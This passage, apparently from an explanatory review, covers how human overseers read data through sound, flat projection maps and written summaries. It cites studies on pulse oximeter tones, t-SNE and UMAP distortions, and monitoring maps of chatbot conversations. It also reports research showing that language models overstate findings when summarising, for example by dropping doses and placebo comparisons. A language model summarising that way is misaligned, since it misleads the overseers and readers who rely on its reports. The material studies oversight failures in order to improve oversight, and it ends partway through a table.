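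One study compared 45 blind or visually impaired people with 435 sighted students from earlier research. The groups mostly agreed about polarity, which is whether a rise in the sound should mean a rise in the data (positive) or a fall (negative), but there were some exceptions. For amounts of money, people who lost their sight before age 18 favored negative polarity and those who lost it later favored positive, though these subgroups were too small for firm conclusions. *Is Sonification Doomed to Fail?* (Neuhoff, 2019) reports that listeners split almost evenly over whether a higher pitch should mean more or less money, and over whether it should mean a larger or smaller size.

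No single polarity can suit listeners who are split over which one to expect, but this may not matter much. In *Evaluating the magnitude estimation approach for designing sonification mapping topologies*, Ferguson and Brewster (2019) had people rank wireless networks by security using only sounds. Reversing the polarity that earlier listeners had expected made no substantial difference to performance.

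That task was simple, and people could learn the rule and then apply it. An overseer who moves between two systems with opposite polarities could still confuse them under pressure. It takes little effort to use one polarity throughout and to play an example of a high and a low value at the start.

### The pulse oximeter's tone

Hospitals use parameter mapping every day. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as saturation falls. *Pulse Oximetry*, a 2026 review, describes simulations in which anesthesiologists noticed low oxygen sooner with a changing pitch than with a fixed one.

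They are much worse at judging how low the oxygen is. Riveros Perez and colleagues played recordings to 60 anesthesia staff in a quiet room. When oxygen saturation stayed at 100%, the staff's estimates were off by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points on average. The error grew to about 3.7 points when saturation was falling, which is when accuracy matters most. Their estimates of a rising heart rate were off by about 22 beats a minute, even though people may be good at comparing tempos.

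Monitors also use different pitches for the same reading. Loeb, Brecknell and Sanderson, in *The Sounds of Desaturation*, surveyed 21 pulse oximeters from eight brands. Riveros Perez and colleagues quote the survey's range for the 100% saturation tone as 479 to 921 Hz. Paterson and colleagues' test tones rose from 150 Hz at 80% saturation to 950 Hz at 100%. On that scale, 479 Hz would mean about 93%, so a tone that indicates full saturation on one monitor could suggest a problem on another.

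The steps on Paterson and colleagues' scale were easy to hear. Each percentage point of oxygen saturation changed the pitch by about 160 cents, more than 18 times the threshold for noticing a difference. Yet people using this standard tone with an alarm while doing other tasks identified the exact saturation only 46% of the time. They had no reference pitch to compare the tone with, so finer hearing would hardly have helped them.

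The team added tremolo (a rapid pulsing of the loudness) when saturation fell to 96% or below, and a sharper sound at 89% or below. Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues tested this on students in *The effectiveness of pulse oximetry sonification* (2016). The 2019 paper describes a test with anesthesiologists and people without clinical experience. Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues then ran a test in a simulated operating room in *Evaluation of an enhanced pulse oximeter auditory display* (2020). The table gives median accuracy for the students and overall accuracy for the other groups.

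| Participants | Named the right range: standard tone | Named the right range: enhanced tone | Noticed crossings of the 96–97% boundary: standard tone | Noticed crossings of the 96–97% boundary: enhanced tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 students | 80% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 25 anesthesiologists and 28 others | 76% | 86% | 57% | 87% |
| 20 anesthesiologists in a simulator | 57% | 100% | 73% | 100% |

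In the simulator, the enhanced tone also cut the average time to notice a crossing from 27.4 seconds to 3.3. It worked well because it changed at the points where a clinician might need to act. But the simulator hid the saturation number, so the gain would probably be smaller for someone who could see it. None of these tests measured what happened to real patients.

A reference tone can also help. In *Novel Pulse Oximetry Sonifications for Neonatal Oxygen Saturation Monitoring*, a fixed tone from the middle of the target range played before every fourth beat whenever a baby's saturation left that range. The tone raised accuracy from 60% to 85% when listeners named the range the saturation was in.

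Sound may also speed up the diagnosis of heart attacks. In *Electrocardiogram sonification accelerates detection of ST elevation myocardial infarction*, Tiesmeier, Tielking and colleagues (2026) had pairs of medical students treat a mannequin that developed a simulated heart attack. Eight pairs had only an ordinary visual display of the heart's electrical signals, while the other seven also heard tones for the part of the signal that changes in this kind of heart attack. After statistical adjustment, the pairs with sound reached the diagnosis 163 seconds sooner, a reduction equal to 56% of the average delay without sound.

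The trial was small, and all the students had practiced with the sounds beforehand. The tones used five pitch levels. *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG*, an earlier paper on the design, explains that three levels seemed too coarse and that continuous pitch varied too much to follow without considerable effort.

### Finding dips in starlight

When a planet passes in front of a star, the star dims slightly. Brown, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the efficacy of sonification for signal detection*, tested whether people could hear such dips with astronify, software that turns brightness into pitch. Participants received simulated records of a star's brightness as sounds, plots or both, and counted the dips. The team measured the strength of each dip as

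strength = depth × √n / scatter,

where n is the number of measurements in the dip and scatter is the typical size of the random noise. The table shows how often people counted correctly when there were one or two dips.

| Strength | Experts: sound | Experts: plot | Experts: both | Non-experts: sound | Non-experts: plot | Non-experts: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 3% | 0% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
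| 5 | 9% | 24% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 15% |
| 7 and 10 | 26% | 70% | 60% | 25% | 38% | 24% |
| 30 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 92% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 85% | 79% | 100% |

Strong dips were easy to find by ear. For medium-strength dips, the 118 experts did far better with plots than with sound, while the 38 non-experts showed no clear difference between the two. The researchers infer that the experts benefited from years of reading plots and that training could improve listening in the same way. This is plausible, but they didn't train anyone, so the experiment can't show how much training would narrow the gap.

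The sound may also have been part of the problem. Its settings imply that about 20 notes overlapped at any moment, and at a strength of 10 the random scatter was about as large as the dip. The software fitted each record's lowest and highest values to a single octave, so the dip produced a smaller change in pitch when there was more noise. Automatic display ranges cause the same problem in images.

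Experts raised more false alarms by ear as well. They reported one or two dips in 12% of the empty records they heard, compared with about 4% of those they saw. This would produce many false alarms in a search where nearly every record is empty.

Adding sound to the plots brought no clear benefit. The researchers mention earlier work by Diaz-Merced in which sound did help people find events hidden in noise once a line moved across the plot in time with it. An overseer given both a plot and sound should probably have such a line to show which part of the plot each sound belongs to.

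### Hearing slope as tempo

An overseer may care less about a value than about how fast it is changing. A typical sonification plays notes at regular intervals, so a steeper rise produces larger jumps in pitch. Fan and colleagues reversed this. Their method plays a note each time the value has changed by a fixed amount, which keeps the jumps equal and makes the notes come faster when the slope is steeper. The time between notes is

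Δt = pitch step / slope.

If each step is one semitone, a slope of two semitones per second produces two notes per second, and doubling the slope doubles the tempo.

Twelve people heard pairs of five-second clips and judged which one represented the steeper slope and by what factor. The spread of their errors was a factor of about 1.3 with variable tempo, 1.7 with a continuous glide and 1.8 with regularly spaced notes. With all three methods, people underestimated the steeper slope when the two differed a lot, but variable tempo reduced this bias.

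Another 18 people judged whether a rising or falling pitch was speeding up or slowing down. The smallest acceleration they could reliably judge, measured as *a* in the formula pitch = *at*² + *bt* + *c*, averaged 0.034 with variable tempo, 0.463 with the glide and 0.480 with regular notes. At these thresholds, the slope of a five-second clip averaging four semitones a second would go from about 3.8 to 4.2 with variable tempo and from 1.6 to 6.4 with regular notes.

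This is a very large improvement, though the listeners were all aged 18 to 34 and heard smooth curves through good headphones. Real measurements are noisy, and small fluctuations could trigger extra notes that sound like a steeper slope. An unchanging value produces no notes, so an overseer couldn't distinguish it from a dead sensor. A quiet background tick that stops when the data stop would let the overseer tell them apart.

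### When AI controls the playback

Sometimes the AI system under review also affects how the data sounds. *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG* (Gomez-Quintana, O’Shea and colleagues, 2022) describes software that turns newborns' brain recordings into sound to help clinicians find seizures. Most of the recorded activity is between 0.5 and 13 Hz, too low to hear, so the software raises its frequency. A neural network estimates the probability of a seizure each second. The software plays the recording more slowly where that probability is higher, and fits an hour into about five seconds.

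Twenty-three clinicians listened to 79 recordings. Their majority vote correctly classified 42 of the 47 babies with seizures and 25 of the 32 without. The standard was the majority judgment of three experts who had read the full recordings. The network alone did worse at every threshold. But a single clinician on a night shift might do worse than the 23 did together.

The five babies whose seizures the clinicians missed show the risk of letting the network set the playback speed. It had given them an average seizure probability of 0.23, compared with 0.79 for the babies whose seizures the clinicians caught. If the network gives a seizure a low probability, the recording plays quickly there, and the clinician has less chance to correct the mistake. The missed seizures also had weaker signals, so some might have been hard to hear at any speed. Playing a random sample of low-probability stretches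 slowly would give clinicians a chance to catch such errors, though it would add some listening time.

### Is sonification too limited?

Neuhoff argues that sonification has largely failed to catch on for complex data, partly because hearing is too coarse. A change in pitch must be about twice as large, in percentage terms, as a change in the length of a line before people notice it. People also locate things about 60 times more precisely by eye than by ear.

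Designers can partly make up for pitch's disadvantage compared with length by spreading data over several octaves. The three octaves from 500 to 4,000 Hz contain more than 400 distinguishable steps, far more than most decisions require. A more serious limit, suggested by the pulse oximeter results, is that people can't reliably remember what each step means.

Neuhoff also objects that properties of sound interfere with one another. A change in loudness can alter the pitch people hear, and a rise in pitch seems larger than an equal fall. A value that merely fluctuates could therefore seem to be climbing. Interference is most harmful when each property represents a different quantity. The enhanced oximeter tone avoids much of the problem by using pitch, tremolo and sharpness for the same quantity, so they reinforce one another.

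Differences between listeners are harder to design around. Musicians are better than other people at distinguishing pitches and following one sound among several. Some people with little musical experience aren't sure what "up" and "down" mean for pitch. Neuhoff adds that many sonification researchers are musicians and may design sounds that other people can't follow.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps listeners. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, musical training improved the detection of acceleration but had little effect on estimates of slope. Riveros Perez and colleagues found no link between musical experience and accuracy among anesthesia staff. In Paterson and colleagues' 2019 test, anesthesiologists did no better than people without clinical experience, although they were more familiar with the standard tone. That result is some evidence against the hope that practice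 alone will make a poor mapping work.

Nees, another sonification researcher, replies that sound can succeed without becoming as common as the bar graph, as long as it conveys the intended information in the right setting. This is compatible with Neuhoff's own advice to rely on timing, where hearing is strong, and to judge a design by how well its weakest intended listeners perform. An average can hide those listeners, and one of them may be the overseer on duty.

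## Placing many-dimensional data on a flat map

Sound can convey one or two changing quantities, but an embedding may contain thousands of numbers. To see a whole collection of embeddings at once, people usually use a projection, which draws each input as a dot on a flat map. Most of these maps are made with principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP. These methods preserve different properties of the data, so a gap between two groups of dots that would be good evidence on one map can be nearly meaningless on another.

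### Principal component analysis

PCA treats the data as a cloud of points and finds the flat surface on which the cloud casts its widest shadow. It subtracts the average from every point, then finds the direction in which the points vary most. Next it finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. The map plots each point's position along these two directions:

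yᵢ = (w₁ · (xᵢ − μ), w₂ · (xᵢ − μ)).

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for point i, μ is the average, and w₁ and w₂ are the two directions. They are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂. The share of the variation that the map shows is

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D),

where D is the number of dimensions. If 64 dimensions vary equally and independently, the share is only 2/64, or about 3%.

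PCA moves each point onto the surface at right angles, like a shadow cast by light shining straight at a wall, so it can shrink the distance between two points but can't stretch it. Groups with a gap between them on the map are therefore at least that far apart in the full data, but groups that overlap may also be far apart, in a direction the map doesn't show. PCA doesn't use a random start, so the same data give the same map, apart from mirror images and rare ties.

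### How t-SNE works

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It largely gives up on distances and tries to keep neighbors together. It begins by converting the distances from each point i into shares of attention:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where k runs over every point except i. Near points get large shares, distant ones get almost nothing, and the shares add up to 1. The width σᵢ determines how quickly attention falls with distance. With n points, t-SNE averages the two directions to get one number per pair:

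pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

It then computes a similar number from the positions y on the map:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

where the sum covers all pairs of different points. Finally, it moves the dots to make the q values match the p values, by reducing

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

This penalizes some errors much more than others. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which is close together in the data but far apart on the map, adds 0.23 to the total. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, which is far apart in the data but close together on the map, adds −0.02. The second error raises the total only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1, so a higher q for one pair leaves less for the others.

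The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly each point's effective number of neighbors. The software adjusts each σᵢ until the entropy of that point's shares equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. If a point's shares were divided equally among 30 others, its perplexity would be exactly 30. Points in crowded regions get a small σᵢ and points in sparse regions get a large one, which removes most of the information about how crowded each region was.

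The software often starts the dots in random positions and moves them step by step until no small move improves the map. Many arrangements meet this condition, so another random seed can produce a different map. Starting from the PCA positions makes the result more repeatable, but it is still only one of the possible maps.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018, links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbors and gives each link a strength v between 0 and 1. It gives each pair of dots a closeness w on the same scale, then tries to reduce

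Σ [v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

The first term in UMAP's loss function pulls linked dots together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. The number-of-neighbors setting has much the same effect as perplexity in t-SNE. UMAP also involves random choices, and it shares most of t-SNE's weaknesses.

### Why every flat map distorts

At most three points can all be the same distance apart on a flat surface, as the corners of an equilateral triangle are. The only spot equally far from all three corners is the triangle's center, but its distance to each corner is only 58% of the distance between corners. In three dimensions, a fourth point can sit above the center, forming a pyramid with all four corners the same distance apart.

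The problem gets worse with more points. Suppose the closest two dots on a map are a distance d apart and the farthest two are D apart. Discs of radius d/2 around the dots don't overlap, and they all fit inside a disc of radius D + d/2 centered on any one dot. Comparing areas gives n(d/2)² ≤ (D + d/2)², so

D/d ≥ (√n − 1) / 2.

If 10,000 points are all the same distance from one another in the original data, the farthest pair on any flat map of them must be at least 49.5 times as far apart as the closest pair.

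In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) studied measurements of gene activity in individual mouse cells. They found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which every cell was about equally far from every other. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but both kinds of group had the same scattered appearance on the UMAP map.

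They also calculate that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions, which overstates the difficulty. The figure matches the formula 8 ln(n)/0.2², which gives enough dimensions for any data set of n cells. A particular data set may need far fewer, and 64-number embeddings never need more than 64.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, show that a flat map usually cannot even keep neighbors close and non-neighbors farther apart. They treat the data as a list of which pairs are neighbors, and prove that for nearly all such lists the number of dimensions required grows with the number of points. An older result they cite, by Reiterman and colleagues, implies that with 1,000 points, at least 99.9% of all possible lists need 67 or more ordinary dimensions to reproduce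 exactly.

"Nearly all" here means nearly all possible lists, most of which are random and unlike anything a sensor or model would produce. But Snoeck and colleagues also prove that the number of dimensions required typically grows, though slowly, when each point has only a few neighbors or when the data contain clear clusters.

### What a reader can infer

The table compares what PCA and the two neighbor-based methods support.

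| Reading | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| These two nearby dots are similar | Uncertain, since they may differ in hidden directions | Often true, but the exact neighbors are unreliable |
| This separate cluster is a real group | The gap is real, but may be small compared with hidden variation | Possible, and worth checking in the full data |
| These two clusters are very different | Supported, because the distance shown is a minimum | Not supported |
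| This large cluster is more varied than that small one | Supported only for the directions shown | Not supported |
| This dot is an extreme outlier | Supported | The map can't show how extreme |
| There are no outliers | Not supported | Not supported |

Bioconductor's *Visualization*, a guide for biologists, explains the warning about cluster size: t-SNE inflates dense clusters and compresses sparse ones. This happens because t-SNE gives each point its own σᵢ.

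### Counting the neighbors that survive

The most direct check of a projection is neighbor overlap. For each point, list its k nearest neighbors in the full data (set A) and on the map (set B). The overlap is the share of A that is also in B:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k.

Many papers report the Jaccard distance instead, which is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common:

J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

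For example, suppose someone makes six recordings at 01:00, 05:00, 08:00, 13:00, 20:00 and 23:00 and wants to know which times of day are close. A 24-hour clock is a circle, so 23:00 and 01:00 are two hours apart. A timeline that runs from midnight to midnight cuts the circle and puts them at opposite ends. With k = 2, the neighbors are:

| Recording | Nearest two on the clock | Nearest two on the timeline | Overlap |
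|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 23:00, 05:00 | 05:00, 08:00 | 1/2 |
| 05:00 | 08:00, 01:00 | 08:00, 01:00 | 2/2 |
| 08:00 | 05:00, 13:00 | 05:00, 13:00 | 2/2 |
| 13:00 | 08:00, 20:00 | 08:00, 20:00 | 2/2 |
| 20:00 | 23:00, 01:00 | 23:00, 13:00 | 1/2 |
| 23:00 | 01:00, 20:00 | 20:00, 13:00 | 1/2 |

The average overlap is 0.75 and the average Jaccard distance is 0.33. All the damage is around midnight, where the timeline cut the circle.

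Overlap treats a near miss and a gross error alike. Two other measures take the size of the error into account. Trustworthiness penalizes intruders, which are neighbors on the map that aren't neighbors in the data:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ (r − k),

where r is the intruder's rank in the full data (3 if it is the third-nearest point). Continuity uses the same formula for lost neighbors, which are close in the data but not on the map, with r as their rank on the map. Both measures equal 1 if every neighborhood survives.

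In the example, the factor in brackets is 1/30. The intruders are 08:00 for the first recording (rank 4), 13:00 for the fifth (rank 3) and 13:00 for the last (rank 5). Their ranks exceed k by 2, 1 and 3, so T = 1 − 6/30 = 0.8. The three lost neighbors all rank fifth on the timeline, so each exceeds k by 3 and continuity is 1 − 9/30 = 0.7. Continuity is lower than T because the main fault is a tear.

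### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP heavily to display the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, so the best evidence on these maps comes from their field. In *A novel metric reveals previously unrecognized distortion in dimensionality reduction*, Cooley, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compared each cell's 20 nearest neighbors before and after projection. For about 24,000 cells from the hydra, a small freshwater animal, the average Jaccard distance was around 0.9 with either method, so a typical cell kept about 4 of its 20 neighbors.

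t-SNE can distort neighborhoods even when it doesn't have to flatten the data. Cooley and colleagues also generated points on a 20-dimensional sphere and stored them as lists of 100 numbers, 80 of which were zero. Dropping the zeros would preserve every neighborhood, and PCA recovered the sphere without distortion. t-SNE generally had Jaccard distances above 0.75, even when its output had all 20 dimensions.

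Chari and Pachter found average distances above 0.7 with 30 neighbors, and concluded that these maps do more harm than good in exploring data. To show how arbitrary the maps could be, they trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced those scores but objected that both measures concern distance, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures of neighborhoods and clusters on the same three data sets. The table compares the methods, using ten neighbors per cell.

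| | t-SNE and UMAP | Flat PCA map and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type correctly predicted from neighbors on the map | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Original neighbors kept | 15–40% | Under 5% |

The two sides' numbers are compatible. A map that keeps only 4 of a cell's 20 neighbors is poor for finding which cells are most alike, but 4 is still more than 200 times what chance would give among 24,000 cells. The new neighbors are usually of the same type as the lost ones, so a map can get individual cells' neighbors wrong and still put the types in the right places.

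One weakness of the defense is that the cell types came from clustering the same data. Lause and colleagues responded by simulating cells whose true types they knew, and got the same ranking. This resolves the concern about the ranking, but not a related problem that Chari and Pachter raise. Common software uses one list of neighbors both to define clusters and to draw the map, so the clusters and the map will agree even if the list is wrong.

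The two teams also disagree about how to interpret cell types that look more separate on the map than in the full data. Lause and colleagues suspect that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide and may not be worth preserving. This is plausible for noisy gene measurements, but it means that a map can be useful because it doesn't match the data's distances. An overseer couldn't then use that map to judge how different two groups are.

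Chari and Pachter give an example of how this can affect a decision. They combined two sets of pancreas cells with each of two competing methods. The methods mixed the sets about equally well in the full data, but the UMAP maps showed good mixing for one and poor mixing for the other. Anyone choosing a method from the maps would have had a clear preference that the full data didn't support.

Both teams accept that flat maps distort distances, and neither would use one for measurements. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then checking those hypotheses in the full data. Their position is better supported, as long as people actually do the checking.

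### False clusters and hidden outliers

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that the early stage of t-SNE will show well-separated clusters if the data contain them. An overseer needs the converse, that clusters on the map correspond to clusters in the data, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2026) proves that they may not.

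Their proof relies on the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't affect t-SNE. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies each exponential by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Suppose each point in two clusters is 1 unit from the other points in its own cluster and 3 units from those in the other cluster. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76. Points in the other cluster were three times as far away and are now only 0.4% farther, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both data sets.

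Real data can change in this way. Giving every point its own extra dimension, with a value of √500 for that point and zero for the rest, adds exactly 1,000 to each squared distance. Random noise across many dimensions has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Ignoring that amount can help t-SNE find real clusters under noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, but the map doesn't show whether the clusters were strong in the original data.

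The silhouette score measures this in the full data. For each point, let a be its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

S = (b − a) / max(a, b).

It is 0.67 for the first data set above and 0.004 for the second. Bergam and colleagues built a similar impostor for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's clusters were far weaker, yet its t-SNE map looked nearly identical to the original's. But the impostor kept every cell's neighbors in the same order of closeness, so its map misrepresented the size of the differences but not their order.

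They also took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes produced very different maps, some with obvious clusters. The team chose the changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often false clusters arise by accident. They are still a realistic worry, because distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal.

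Adding a single point can also ruin a correct map. The team drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the overall average, the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the center of a round cloud is only about 71% as far from each point as the points are from one another, so the new point became the nearest neighbor of almost every other point and pulled them all together. The added point hardly changed the PCA map, and it affected UMAP less than t-SNE.

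Outliers have the opposite problem. Each point's attention shares must add up to 1, so t-SNE assigns neighbors even to an extremely remote point and draws it near them. Bergam and colleagues prove that for large data sets, the gap between one point and the rest in a finished t-SNE map can't be wider than about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 map units, if the rest are less than one unit across). In practice the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with ordinary records.

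### Points that jump between clusters

A small change in the data can move a dot a long way across the map, though people often assume it won't. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, tested this by keeping a finished map fixed and calculating where one added point would go. They moved the point gradually from the center of one cluster to the center of another that overlapped it. Its dot stayed with the first cluster until the point was nearly halfway, then jumped across the gap to the second when the point moved another 1% of the distance.

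A point midway between two groups therefore looks like a clear member of one of them. Liu and colleagues call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because the map hides real uncertainty. They found another kind of discontinuity at low perplexity, where dots get stuck in many small local minima of the loss function and form clusters that aren't in the data.

They propose a score for each kind. The perturbation score moves a point's data by a moderate amount in several directions and records how far its dot would travel:

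sᵢ = maxₑ ‖f(xᵢ + e) − f(xᵢ)‖,

where f gives the position on the map and e is the change to the data. A high score means that the dot could easily have landed somewhere else. The singularity score measures sensitivity to extremely small changes. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the objective curves around the dot.

In a test on a rolled-up sheet that t-SNE had torn in two, the perturbation score marked the tear. Two earlier methods, EMBEDR and scDEED, compare a point's neighborhood with what chance would produce, and they marked most of the sheet as unreliable. That warning is fair if the neighbors are scrambled everywhere, but it doesn't show where the tear is.

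The computing time is manageable. Singularity scores for 5,000 images took 16 seconds on a laptop. Exact perturbation scores took 35 seconds per image, or about two days for all 5,000, but shortcuts reduced this to less than half a second per image.

Both scores rely on the assumption that adding one point barely affects the others. This held in the four data sets the team checked, where removing a point changed the maps by 3–7%. Bergam and colleagues' single point at the center breaks the assumption completely, so these scores may fail when someone plants data to disrupt the map.

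An overseer should also compare several maps. For maps r and s of the same data, the stability of point i is

|Nᵣ(i) ∩ Nₛ(i)| / k,

where N is the set of its k nearest neighbors on each map. Comparing maps with different seeds tests the effect of the random start, which is a hallucinator if it changes the picture. Fixing the seed only hides the problem. The settings need testing too: when Chari and Pachter changed the number of neighbors from 5 to 50, groups of cells that had seemed unique to one condition disappeared. Low stability is a good reason to distrust a pattern, but high stability doesn't prove it real, because every run can repeat the same distortion.

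### A disputed map of human genomes

In February 2024, the All of Us Research Program, a US government health study, published an analysis of about 245,000 people's genomes in *Nature*. One figure was a UMAP plot that colored each person by self-reported race or ethnicity. The colors formed large, fairly distinct patches. Several geneticists objected that readers would take this as evidence that races are separate genetic groups, when most human genetic variation occurs within populations and ancestry varies gradually.

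The critics' concern was mainly with what the picture implied. UMAP hadn't used the race labels to place the dots, and groups with different ancestry do differ genetically on average. But the method favors separate clumps, and it has no rule for placing someone with mixed ancestry between the groups their ancestors came from. PCA does have one. If a person's genetic data are a mixture of groups A and B, with a share s from A, their expected position is

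y = s·y_A + (1 − s)·y_B,

which is on the straight line between the two groups. A UMAP map can pull the same person into one patch, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues' test point jumped.

The figure also included a second chart, which showed the mixture of ancestries in each person's genome. That chart corrected the impression for anyone who studied both, but the map was more striking and easier to share. As with the deep blue pictures of Neptune, the image reached people who didn't know what specialists knew to ignore. A PCA plot would have been safer for showing the public how groups relate, although it would have hidden some finer structure.

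### How often experts misuse these maps

Specialists in data visualization make similar mistakes. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 visual analysis papers that used projections. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Authors often used the two methods to judge distances between points or clusters, cluster density, or how well classes separate. PCA is better suited to all of these tasks. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for choosing their method.

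The count depends on judgment. In the journal version of the review, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) report that two coders' classifications agreed only moderately well before they discussed their differences (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect). The review also can't show how many conclusions were false, because "misuse" means that a method didn't suit the task.

Interviews with 12 researchers who use projections suggest why the problem persists. Eight had adjusted settings by hand to get an attractive or easy-to-interpret map with well-separated clusters, four of them without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticize anything else. Five followed colleagues' advice, and two had asked ChatGPT. An overseer who receives one polished map should therefore ask how many other versions its maker rejected.

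The team also interviewed eight experts on projections. Five blamed software that makes t-SNE and UMAP easier to run than the alternatives, and two suspected that people are naturally drawn to clear clusters. The 2025 version recommends letting software choose the method and settings, which would prevent some cherry-picking. The 2026 version is more cautious because full automation could discourage people from learning how projections work.

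Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers, partly because people in an experiment did this better with them than with PCA. This seems to contradict Bergam and colleagues' fraud example, probably because "outlier" covers different things. A map may help people notice a dot that fits poorly into any cluster but still hide a record that is extremely far from everything else. An overseer looking for rare dangers should assume that t-SNE could hide them.

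### Inspecting AI models and conversations

Developers use these maps to see how a model groups its inputs. Liu and colleagues mapped inputs to a network trained to recognize ten kinds of object, and included photographs of textures, which the network had never learned to classify. On the t-SNE map, some textures landed inside the tight clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. An overseer would probably have mistaken them for ordinary members of those classes, although their embeddings were ambiguous.

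The perturbation score helped identify these textures. In three selected clusters, it ranked a texture above an ordinary image 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is useful for choosing which images to inspect first, but it would miss too many textures to serve as the only safeguard.

A company can map conversations with its chatbot in the same way, by turning each conversation into an embedding and projecting the embeddings onto a flat map. An overseer who sees a separate island of 300 conversations on a map of 100,000 may decide to look closer. The 300 might share a dangerous purpose, or only a language or a standard opening sentence. The overseer should be able to tell which by reading a random sample from the island and another from the nearest cluster. The silhouette score, calculated from the full embeddings, then shows whether the gap is large or only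 looks large on the map.

The lack of an island is much weaker evidence. If 50 of the conversations ask for help with crimes, the map may scatter them among harmless conversations about chemistry, banking and computers. The overseer can avoid the map's distortions by listing the nearest neighbors of a known harmful example in the full embedding. This won't find harmful conversations that the embedding itself places far from that example, so the overseer should also read a random sample of the whole collection.

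## Summarizing data in words

Reading 100,000 chatbot conversations at one minute each would take a person about ten months of full-time work, so most overseers will read a summary instead. The same is true of sensor logs, collections of studies, and the records of AI agents that take hundreds of steps on a task. An overseer can check any sentence in these summaries against its source, because the source is something a person can read. (This is not true of descriptions of a model's internal activity, which are based on numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.) Checking whether a summary leaves out something important is much harder, because it can mean reading everything.

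### Four kinds of error

Suppose a methane monitor at a pumping station produces a log for one day, with 20 hours of normal readings, three hours with no readings and one hour of raised readings. The log also includes a warning that the monitor can miss small leaks in strong wind. A summary of this log could go wrong in four ways.

| Error | Text of the summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Readings were normal except for one hour." | The three hours without data are missing. |
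| Invention | "Maintenance work caused the rise." | The log contains no cause. |
| Lost qualifier | "The monitor detects leaks at the station." | The warning about small leaks and wind is missing. |
| Misplaced emphasis | Two paragraphs on humidity, then a clause about the raised readings | Every statement is true, but a hurried reader could miss the rise. |

An omission creates a confuser, because a log with the three-hour gap and a log without it could have the same summary. Language models also choose words partly at random, so two summaries of the same log can emphasize different things. This randomness creates a hallucinator if it changes what the overseer concludes.

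Comparing each sentence of a summary with the log will reveal invented claims and most lost qualifiers. To find omissions, someone has to decide what the summary should have contained.

### How language models broaden research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as broad if it was a generic, stated a result in the present tense or recommended an action. A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events."

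In one example, a study found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, but omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

All ten models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that had one.

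| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
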